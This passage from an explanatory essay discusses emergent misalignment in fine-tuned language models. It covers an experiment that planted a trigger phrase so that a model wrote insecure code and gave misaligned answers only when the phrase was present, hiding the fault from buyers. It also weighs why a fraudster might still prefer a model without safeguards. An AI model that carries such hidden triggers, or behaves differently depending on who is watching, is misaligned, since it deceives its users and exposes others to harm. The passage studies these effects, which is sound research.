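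The misalignment can also be hard to notice. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. The model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost none when it was absent, so a buyer who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong. But researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to realign a model that had become misaligned in this way. A developer that discovers the problem can probably fix it easily, though a criminal may not check for it.

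All these experiments mostly measured the text the models produced. A model that writes about enslaving humanity may still do its owner's paperwork reliably, and some open-weight models showed a much weaker effect than GPT-4o. The risk of misalignment probably wouldn't deter the fraudster anyway. In the example at the start, a model without safeguards was worth 118 to him and an aligned one 88. If harmful training also made the model misaligned and spoiled 6 per cent of its work, it would still be worth 112. He would prefer the aligned model only if the misbehaviour cost him more than 30, and he wouldn't count harm to anyone else.
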